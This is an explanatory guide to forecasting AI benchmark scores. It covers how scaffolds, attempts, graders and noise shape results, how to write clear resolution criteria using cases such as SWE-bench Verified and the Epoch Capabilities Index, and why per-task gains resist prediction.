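# Forecasting AI benchmark results: how to write, answer and judge specific predictions

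## What a forecast of a benchmark result consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's answers. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because the tasks stay the same, people can compare this year's models with last year's and predict how next year's will do. A forecast of a benchmark result states such a prediction in numbers, before anyone knows the result, and precisely enough to check later.

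Benchmarks test models on very different tasks. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions with four possible answers each. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days.

A benchmark suite is a collection of many benchmark tasks, often summarized by one average score. One current suite is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests, which range from 40 to 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains 10 points on it gains one point on the index.

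### Where a score comes from

On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 bookkeeping tasks, the best model now solves 80, a score of 40%. That score depends on at least four things: the model, the software around it, the number of attempts and the grader.

The software around a model is its scaffold. It gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test, and turns the model's text into actions such as opening a file. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an "agent" means testing the scaffold and model together. Epoch AI's essay *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

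The number of attempts matters because a model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Evaluators write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 75% chance on each attempt at a task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. How much extra attempts add depends on how the model's failures are spread across tasks, and real models fall somewhere between two extremes. On the bookkeeping benchmark, a model with a 40% chance on every task would reach 78% with three attempts, since 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. A model that always solves the same 80 tasks and never the other 120 would stay at 40% however often it tried.

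The grader decides whether an answer is right, and can be a program that runs tests, a second AI model, or a person. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores on the index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points even though the model itself had not changed.

Smaller settings also affect the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that in its runs of FrontierMath, the model may run code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem. A tester who set a lower limit would be giving a harder test under the same name. One model can therefore have several scores without anyone misreporting results. Anthropic announced a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%,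 give or take 3 percentage points, across 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their settings.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how far this undermines talk of "the best model". They calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in results, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences rather than accidents of the test. Across nine benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of model and scaffold as a pair, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models alone. Adding tasks would hardly help. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153, because extra tasks average out the luck of which tasks were chosen but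 don't change the fact that some models suit some scaffolds better. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings, which is a problem for forecasters because they usually have to predict a score.

### Points, floors and ceilings

A percentage point is the unit of difference between two percentages. If the bookkeeping score rises from 40% to 50%, it gains 10 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 25%, since 10 is a quarter of 40. A rise from 80% to 90% is also 10 points, but the relative gain is 12.5%, and the failures are cut in half. If the current score is 40%, a forecast that "scores will improve by 25%" could mean a rise to 50% or to 65%. Published sources are often unclear about which measure they use. The 11% and 15% that Epoch AI gives for a change of scaffold are presumably percentage points, but the essay doesn't specify the unit.

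Multiple-choice benchmarks also have a guessing floor, the average score from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options per question and 10% with ten. A model that knows the answer to a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest will score 40% on average on a four-option test (20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%). To make benchmarks comparable, Epoch AI rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero, which turns that 40% into 20%. Models can still score below the floor. Three older ones scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond because they did not put their answers in the format Epoch AI requires to award points.

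Faulty questions lower the highest achievable score below 100%, because a model that answers correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a very widely used exam covering many subjects, contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. For the main part of the old version, Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% and rescales scores so that 57% counts as full marks and an old score of 40% becomes about 70%.

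Such ceilings are estimates, though, and models sometimes exceed them. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the problem never mentions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, which would suggest a ceiling near 84%. But by September 2026 the top score on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, another independent tester, was 97%. Memorization may be part of the reason. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recite details of some problems or their solutions, evidently from its training data, and a model that has seen the missing function name can pass an unfair test.

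A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. Because scores have a floor and a ceiling, progress often follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off.

Some results are not percentages. The research organisation METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, at which it estimates that a model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80%. The forms of forecast below work for both hours and percentages.

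### Three ways to state a forecast

Suppose it is December 2026, the best published score on the bookkeeping benchmark is 40%, and somebody wants to know what the best score will be at the end of 2027.

A forecasting question can be yes/no, such as whether the best published score will reach 70% by 31 December 2027. The answer is a probability, say 25%. The forecasting site Metaculus allows probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so nobody can claim certainty. A forecast of 25% means that out of many events to which the forecaster gives 25%, about a quarter should happen, though it is easy to misread as "no".

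When a question asks for the score itself, the answer is a median with an interval. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below, such as 62%. The interval shows how sure the forecaster is. An 80% interval from 50% to 78% leaves a one-in-ten chance of a result below 50% and the same chance of one above 78%. An interval is of little use without its percentage, because one forecaster might give "50 to 78" as a 95% interval and another as a 50% interval. On Metaculus, forecasters go beyond these three numbers and draw a whole curve over the possible values.

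Forecasters can also fix the score and predict the date, for example when the best score will first reach 70%. The answer might be a median of June 2028, with an 80% interval from September 2027 to the end of 2031. Forecasters should leave some probability for "never", since evaluators may abandon the benchmark first.

All of these numbers describe a single set of beliefs, so they have to agree. The best score on record normally cannot fall, so "at least 70% on 31 December 2027" and "first reached 70% on or before 31 December 2027" are the same event. A forecaster who gives it 25% must put a quarter of the probability at or above 70% when asked for the score, and a quarter before 2028 when asked for the date. Naming October 2027 as the median date would contradict that 25%. Checking one form against another is a quick way to catch careless numbers.

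A survey can ask for both numbers and dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The median forecast for when the time horizon would reach 8 hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

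### Why "the best score on 31 December" is uncertain

The answer to a question about the best published score depends not only on the ability of AI models but also on which models have been released and tested, and on how scores vary between runs. Suppose that on 31 December 2027 a developer has an in-house model that would score 75% on the bookkeeping benchmark. The best model available to customers would score 68%, but nobody has tested it yet. The best tested model would average 64% over many runs, but its tester published only one run, which scored 66%, so the answer is 66%.

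The part of a forecast that most people have in mind is how capable models will become, and this can change fast. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast for the end of the year.

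A strong model also has to be released before the deadline, and the question needs a definition of "released". In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index with 60, but Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as unavailable at the time. The best model people could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56. Whether the best score was 60 or 56 therefore depended on the wording of the question. Outside testers such as Epoch AI have no results of their own for models that developers use only internally.

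A forecast of a benchmark result also depends on somebody running the test and publishing the score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a forecasting survey in which this was an issue. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, the final figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven, and two strong rivals, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had no eligible result. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, some forecasters expected developers to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny. They were wrong, but the concern was reasonable. Organizations also stop testing models on older benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

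Measurement error is the variation in scores that remains when the model and benchmark stay the same. For a single run on n questions with an average score p, the standard error due to chance is at most √(p(1−p)/n). For GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions and a score of 77%, that is about 3 points. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that varying the instructions to one model gave averages from 74% to 80%, differences it could not tell from noise. Averaging over 16 runs cuts the chance error to a quarter of that of one run, but does not remove the effect of differences in equipment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench rose by 6 points between the tightest and the most generous computing resources, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than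 3 points unless the setups match.

These errors do not cancel out in a record score, because it is the highest of many results. A lucky run can set the record, but an unlucky one doesn't lower it. Testers also revise their methods. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and it notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that the models it retested improved significantly. When the deadline is a few weeks away, release dates, testing and noise can easily matter more than growth in ability, but over a year or two growth in ability will usually matter most.

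A forecaster therefore first settles on a question that uses a measure steady enough to predict and has resolution criteria, the written rules for how, from which source and on what date somebody will decide the outcome. The forecaster then starts from past results, allows for the uncertainties above, and gives a probability, a median with an interval, or a date. After the deadline, somebody decides the outcome under those criteria and grades the forecast with a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading probability forecasts.

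## Turning a vague claim about AI into a question that can be checked

"AI will soon take over bookkeeping" is not yet a forecast, because nobody could show it was wrong. If some firms dismiss their bookkeepers and others hire more, people on both sides can say they were right. Operationalization means replacing such a claim with a specific event or number that people can check. The writer works out which decision or disagreement the question is for, finds something observable that is relevant to it, sets a number and then writes the resolution criteria.

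### From a decision to a number

Suppose an accounting firm must decide in January 2028 whether to renew its contract with an outside team of bookkeepers, and wants to know whether a model it can buy will do the work well enough. If the tasks in the bookkeeping benchmark resemble the firm's own, it makes sense to forecast the best score among models on sale, excluding any that only their developers can use. The firm estimates that checking and correcting a model's work will cost less than the contract once the model gets 70% of tasks right. It can therefore ask whether any model on sale will score at least 70% on the benchmark by 31 December 2027.

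To settle a disagreement, two people need a question to which they expect different answers, and such a question can be hard to find. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI points out that a crucial difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark gains indicate progress toward AGI. Next year's score on a coding test might surprise neither of them, so they would learn more from a question about effects outside the tests, such as AI companies' revenue.

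METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on a similar disagreement. Researchers had made some progress in measuring how well AI does AI research, but they disagreed about whether automating that research would transform the economy. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for predictions, partly to find where experts disagreed most.

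If no decision supplies the threshold, the writer should choose one that leaves forecasters unsure. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's single number for a model's general ability, estimated from scores on many benchmarks. The leading score in December 2025 was 154, according to a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 168 by the end of 2026. Almost all forecasters would have expected the score to pass 155, but they would have disagreed about 168. The exact point matters little, though, because a model could clear a threshold by a point through measurement error alone. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

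A number that comes from a decision should stay in the question, even if forecasters find it easy to answer. If they tell the accounting firm there is a 3% chance of a 70% score, the firm can renew its contract with confidence.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear with a thought experiment that Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, called the clarity test. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including the contents of each newspaper and the reading on each instrument, but has no judgment. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means.

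A question should be specific enough that the person judging it doesn't have to ask the writer what it means. "Will AI be good at bookkeeping by the end of 2027?" leaves "good" undefined. "Will AI score 70% on the bookkeeping benchmark by the end of 2027?" is still unclear, because it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each task. If the best model scored 66% with one attempt per task and 74% with three, the judge couldn't tell whether the answer was yes. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells automated forecasts, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The driverless-taxi company could issue a press release, get a testing permit and carry its first paying passenger months apart, and each could count as expanding.

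The test allows questions about opinions. "Will the firm's head of accounts say in January 2028 that the software is good enough?" passes, because the clairvoyant knows the answer. Forecasters then have to predict one person's judgment as well as how good the software will be, which may be acceptable if that person makes the decision.

A question can pass the test and still be the wrong one to ask. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, explain that the clairvoyant answers only unambiguous questions of fact and volunteers nothing. She would tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but not that he should bet on horses instead, or that his opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air. Similarly, she would tell the accounting firm that the best score was 72% without adding that the model had memorized the answers.

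Writers can approximate the test by inventing a few awkward outcomes and asking two colleagues to settle the question separately for each. Wherever the colleagues disagree, the criteria have a gap. FutureSearch suggests reading the reasons forecasters give. If forecasters spend their effort working out what the question means rather than predicting what will happen, the criteria are too loose.

### What the criteria must fix

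*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasters, includes instructions to read the exact event, the source and the date before anything else, since "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning". A benchmark question needs a few more details. For the accounting firm, the criteria might look like this:

| Point to fix | Wording |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | All 200 tasks of version 1, as they stood on 1 December 2026 |
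| Tools and attempts | One attempt per task, with any scaffold. The model may run code and use a spreadsheet but may not search the web. |
| Models that count | Any model that a business in the firm's country can pay to use on 31 December 2027 |
| Who reports the score | The benchmark's maintainers, on their public results page |
| Date | The score is on that page by the end of 31 December 2027, UTC |
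| Changes to the benchmark | If the maintainers replace tasks, only scores on the original 200 count. If they stop testing new models before 1 October 2027, the organizer cancels the question. |

Each of these points has caused trouble in practice, as shown by the survey of 2025 forecasts that AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, ran and Epoch AI reviewed. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) tied its question on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to the 40 tasks that existed in August 2024, because the maintainers might add new ones. OSWorld, a test of computer use, had four leaderboards, depending on whether the model saw screenshots, a text description of the screen or some combination. At the end of 2024, the best score on any of the four was 24.5%, while the best with screenshots alone was 22%.

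The rule on attempts made a bigger difference. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. Picking the best attempt required the tests that grade the answers, which software engineers generally don't have when they fix a bug. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, Binksmith and colleagues accepted the best of 128 attempts because the whole run cost less than paying people for a similar result. Both rules are defensible, but forecasters could not have worked them out from the words "best score". Epoch AI's review of the same survey still lists 71.7% as the starting point for people who answered after the o3 announcement.

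The background information in a question also needs checking. The survey gave 35% as the best Cybench score so far. Its organizers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

A benchmark or rating system may change while a question about it is open. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four risks from its models. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system, dropping persuasion and redefining the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare both questions ambiguous. In Epoch AI's later review, the persuasion question has no answer, but the weapons question counts as a yes. If the questions had included a rule for changes to the rating system, forecasters would have known from the start whether a rating under a new system could count. The revenue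 question had a similar problem when xAI, one of the three companies it covered, bought the social network X. The organizers decided to estimate xAI's revenue from AI alone.

The source matters because two testers can report different numbers for the same model, as Anthropic and Epoch AI did when they published GPQA Diamond scores 10 points apart. The date should include a time zone, and the writer must decide whether it applies to the model's release, the test or the publication of the score.

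People who pass a question on should copy its criteria word for word. According to FutureSearch, summaries that drop the fine print are the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a prediction market "for the wrong reason". Even careful organizers make mistakes. FutureSearch estimates that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are cancelled because of ambiguity or other problems.

### A catalogue of faulty questions

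Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists six faults. The project collected them while building a database of 76 questions about AI progress, which it published in 2019. It found these faults in many of its own questions.

Ambiguity comes from terms with several meanings, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge". A question is underspecified when its criteria leave out something that could happen. For example, a question might resolve as yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. Those criteria would not cover an article that finds the software does better in some settings, such as business meetings, but worse in most others.

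A spurious resolution happens when an event fits a question's wording but not its intention. One question, adapted from a real forecasting tournament, was whether an incident in the South China Sea, where several countries have rival claims, would kill anyone by 2018. The answer would have been yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone aboard. Another question was whether a government would nationalize an AI lab by 2024. A US takeover of Ford to rescue its car business might have counted, because Ford had a research division for self-driving cars. A forecasting question about a benchmark would resolve spuriously if a model scored high because it had memorized the answers.

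Parallel Forecast uses the term "trivial pathways" for cases where the outcome depends mostly on something other than what the question is about. Its example is "When will there be a superhuman Angry Birds agent using no hardcoded knowledge?" Whoever wrote the question presumably wanted to know how fast AI was learning to handle the game's physics. But few people were entering the yearly competition, and results had declined over the years, so the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. A question about the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 had the same weakness, since the answer depended on whether OpenAI would build a new one.

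One question in the database was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. A credible report of such a score on the original tasks would count as a yes. It would also count if a panel of experts judged that a competent lab could very probably build such a model if it tried, or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. With the panel, the answer no longer depends on who happens to try, but the organizers have to find the experts and forecasters have to predict their decision.

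Failed parameter tuning means choosing a number that makes the question uninteresting. For example, "Will global investment in AI research be below $100 trillion in 2020?" had an obvious answer. The problem is harder to spot in a question about when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs. A few odd jobs, such as "underwater basket weaving", could make that date much later than the date for 99.999%.

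The last fault is that a question can reward dishonest answers. A forecaster who thinks the world has a 10% chance of ending in 2024 will still score best by entering the lowest number the site allows, because the forecast will be scored only if the world doesn't end.

### Three drafts of one claim

Suppose somebody said in December 2024 that "AI will be much better at software work next year". Since 2025 is over, it is possible to see how different versions of the question would have turned out. A first draft might be:

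> Will AI be much better at software engineering on 31 December 2025 than on 31 December 2024?

This adds a deadline and a point of comparison, and it still covers everything the speaker cares about. But "much better" has no agreed meaning, and naming a general measure, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, doesn't help enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) collects estimates of that speed-up. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times. Two honest judges could reach opposite verdicts by choosing different sources. A second draft therefore names a test:

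> Will an AI system score at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025?

People can now look up the answer, and many published predictions are no more specific than this. *AI and Its Consequences*, for example, gives an 85% probability that a frontier AI system will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best score it found was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The original forecast did not fix the number of attempts, so a reader could still argue that a coding agent should have several tries. If the second draft had used a threshold of 70% and a deadline of 31 December 2024, the answer would have depended on how many attempts were allowed, since o3's 71.7% was the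 best of five.

The draft has also lost most of what "software work" means. SWE-bench Verified consists of small repairs to existing Python projects, while programmers also design new systems, maintain them for years and talk to the people who use them. As some forecasters in the AI Digest survey noted, many labs tune their models for this benchmark, so scores could rise faster than general skill at programming. A third draft settles the remaining details:

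> Will a model that the public can use on 31 December 2025 score at least 85% on the original 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per problem and no access to the tests that grade it? The developer or an independent tester must publish the score and settings by 31 January 2026. If nobody publishes a score for any model released after 30 June 2025, the organizer cancels the question.

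The final score under the survey's similar rules was 80.9%, so the answer would have been no. The third draft leaves little room for dispute, but it excludes unreleased models and any gains from letting a model try several times, which might matter to some readers. A score of 81% would also get the same "no" as a score of 60%. AI Digest kept that distinction by asking for the best score instead of setting a threshold. Neither version covers the parts of software work that the second draft left out.

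The draft would be useless for 2027 even with new dates, because the best scores are already close to 100% and leading testers have dropped the benchmark. A writer would have to start again from the original claim and find a harder test.

### The 2026 capability-index question

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey from the makers of the 2025 one, with a closing date of 25 January. One question was about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026. Its wording appears on Manifold in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which is described there as matching the survey question.

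Under the main criterion, the answer is the highest index score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Most of the remaining text deals with ways that number could be misleading.

Under one clause, the most recent official scores at the end of the year count even if Epoch AI revises its method, rescales the index or changes the set of benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the judge may adjust them to be comparable with those from when the question opened, or declare the question ambiguous. A question about the index needs such a clause because the units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI could add 50 points to every model's score without any model getting better. The other Manifold question, which supplied the figure of 154, only defines "Epoch Capabilities Index" as Epoch AI's metric, so a rescaling could turn a no into a yes.

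Epoch AI seems to have changed the index during 2026. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, it used to score different settings of a model separately and now takes each model's strongest result across settings. If that means the best overall setting, the top score should hardly move, since that setting would have ranked first anyway. If Epoch AI now combines the best result on each benchmark from different settings, the top score could rise without a better model. The clause sets no threshold for how large a change must be before the scores "change their meaning", so the judge, Eli Lifland, has to decide.

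Other conditions keep the comparison with people fair. An AI system may use tools and scaffolds, but it must not cost more to run than paying humans for work of the same standard. The criteria include a formula for this limit. Suppose a test has five tasks that would cost $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 to have a person solve, and the AI solves three of them. The judge adds the costs of the three cheapest tasks, which makes $60, and then adds the highest of those three costs, $30, for each of the two unsolved tasks. The AI's run may therefore cost up to $120.

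The formula works for a single benchmark, but the index combines 37. If the leading model were too expensive on four of them, the judge would have to drop the model or estimate a new index score without those results, and the criteria don't specify which. The organizers appear to have reused rules from questions about single benchmarks. It would have been simpler to accept Epoch AI's published score whatever the model cost to run.

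The judge may also include a model released in 2026 but evaluated later. This makes the answer depend less on how quickly Epoch AI works in December, but the clause sets no deadline for the evaluation, so a result from March 2027 could in theory change the answer.

The question technically passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would know what Lifland will decide. For ordinary forecasters, his discretion adds some uncertainty, though probably much less than AI progress does. Bettors on Manifold spread their probability widely, with 29% on a score from 170 up to 175, 21% on the range just below and 19% on the range just above.

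The survey's question on software engineering, about how long METR's time horizon takes to double, has a comparable clause. Under Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the judge will use a new set of METR tasks only if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old ones of the same length.

### How exact a question should be

Some forecasters think that exact criteria often fail to capture what people want to know. The debate is strongest over AGI, which has no standard definition, so a question about it needs a substitute. If the substitute is a list of tests, AI may pass them all and still be unable to hold a job. If it is "every task that humans can do", a few minor tasks may delay the date until long after the changes that people worry about.

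Readers also tend to remember the headline and forget the criteria. One report took a Metaculus date of 2042 for "AGI" as the date when AI would be better than humans at all relevant tasks, although the criteria did not require that. Specialists can make this kind of mistake too. Binksmith and colleagues asked their respondents when AI would do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than human workers, but Epoch AI's review describes the same answers as being about every task, "seemingly including robotics". The median of 2030 appears with both descriptions, although only the second would cover physical work such as plumbing.

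People can reinterpret a loosely worded prediction once they know what happened. Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". *2025 in AI predictions* objects that this sounds like a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries, whereas Anthropic's full description only covers tasks that such people could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. A judge could reasonably mark the prediction right on one reading and wrong on the other.

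A forecaster can keep a broad question and still make part of it checkable. *AI and Its Consequences* predicts whether AIs will "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, and adds that beating superforecasters would count as a yes. This settles the clearest successes but leaves borderline cases open. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a low and a high bar for its predictions. One high bar requires AI to turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure with at least ten hours of play that the author considers as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an admired example of the genre. It is hard to imagine a benchmark capturing this better, but other people can't check the result without asking the author.

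Asking several imperfect questions is often better than looking for one perfect question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has become much better at software work. Each of three questions has an 80% chance of a yes if it has and a 20% chance if it has not. One yes raises the probability from 50% to 80%, and three raise it to 98%, since 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) is about 0.98. This assumes that each question's chance of a misleading answer is independent of the others. If the questions use three coding benchmarks that labs all tune their models for, all three could produce misleading yeses, so three yeses would be little stronger evidence than one. It is better to combine a benchmark with different kinds of evidence, such as a measured speed-up for programmers and the revenue from coding tools.

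*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) lists many questions and rates the importance of each from one to three stars. Its definition of automated labor counts a job as automated even if the replacement is only approximate, like the ordering screens at McDonald's, which do most of what a waiter does but without the personal attention. Sempere warns that settling a question with this definition might take a small research project. An organizer with limited time may do better to ask five questions that are easier to settle and decide in advance how much weight each will get, so that nobody can later pick the one that came out as they hoped.

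## Why gains on individual benchmark tasks are hard to predict

Assuming that a score will keep rising at its recent rate is a reasonable start for forecasting an average over many tasks, but it works badly for a single task. The next model may barely improve on a task where the last one gained a lot, and it may do much better on a task where scores had seemed stuck.

### Vance's comparison of successive gains

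In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance set out the puzzle using scores that AI companies had already published. Developers often train several versions of a model that differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). DeepMind had tested versions of its Gopher model, the largest with 280 billion parameters, on two benchmark suites, BIG-bench and MMLU. BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers, from arithmetic to keeping track of chess pieces. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects, and Vance treated each as a task.

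For each task, Vance calculated the gain from a small Gopher model to one with 7 billion parameters, and then the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU, so tasks with a large first gain did not tend to have a large second gain. We would expect them to if some tasks were easy for AI to learn and others were hard. Progress up to Gopher also did not predict progress from Gopher to Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model.

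Google's PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In a straight-line fit across tasks, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). A separate set of 30 language tasks gave a similar result.

Some readers suspected that using percentages hid a correlation, since a score near 100% has little room to rise. They suggested using log-odds instead, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a score p. On this scale 50% is 0, 88% is about 2 and 98% is about 4, so a gain of a few points counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Vance repeated the Gopher comparison in log-odds and still found a correlation of about zero.

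This was odd because each of the two simplest explanations should produce a correlation. Lasting differences between easy and hard tasks should make it positive, and random error in the scores should make it negative. The two effects could cancel out, but Vance thought they were unlikely to do so every time. Vance suggested that task scores may behave like a stock market index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its next move.

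### The objections

Commenters on Vance's post raised several objections, most of them about noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, while one has 1,534. One commenter pointed out that MMLU's creators advise against drawing conclusions from single subjects and recommend using four broad groups of subjects instead.

Vance replied that noise alone would make the correlation negative, through regression to the mean. If the middle model gets lucky on a task, its score is too high, so the gain before it looks too large and the gain after it looks too small. Bad luck has the opposite effect. Vance simulated 60 tasks with different amounts of noise, and the correlation was negative when there was a lot of noise. The same effect appeared in real data among the smallest Gopher models, where a large gain up to the 7-billion-parameter model tended to follow a small one.

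Other commenters blamed the guessing floor. On MMLU, the Gopher models with up to 7 billion parameters scored close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. If neither of two models can do a task, the difference between their scores is mostly luck and cannot predict anything. Vance answered that the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 400-million one by far more than chance could explain, and that subtracting 14 points from the MMLU scores before converting them to log-odds left the correlation at zero. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a small average improvement across dozens of tasks can be statistically certain even though the gain on each task is mostly noise.

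The writer Gwern objected that comparing one pair of models gives a single observation, however many tasks the comparison covers: "You don't have 'n = 62', you have 'n = 1'". Gwern argued that splitting a benchmark into 62 tasks doesn't produce 62 observations, just as splitting those tasks into questions wouldn't produce thousands. Vance countered that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary, since questions within a task resemble each other far more than they resemble questions from other tasks.

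Both have a point. Sixty tasks show how gains varied between those particular models. But if the 7-billion-parameter Gopher happened to learn arithmetic badly, every arithmetic task would show a small gain followed by a large one, and adding arithmetic questions would only measure that accident more precisely. Learning whether past gains predict future gains in general requires many models, and Vance had only three families of them.

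### How signal and noise can cancel

A short derivation shows how much signal a correlation of zero can hide. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the true scores of a small, a medium and a large model on one task, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in measuring them. The measured gains are then:

- first gain = (T₂ − T₁) + (e₂ − e₁)
- second gain = (T₃ − T₂) + (e₃ − e₂)

The error of the medium model, e₂, raises the first gain and lowers the second by the same amount. The effect shows up in the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together across tasks (a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). If the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores, all the other error terms drop out, and what remains is:

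covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − variance of e₂

The result is zero whenever the two terms on the right are equal. Suppose the true gains vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of e₂ is then 25, and each measured gain has a variance of 10² + 5² + 5² = 150. The measured correlation depends on the true one as follows:

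| Correlation between true gains | Correlation between measured gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

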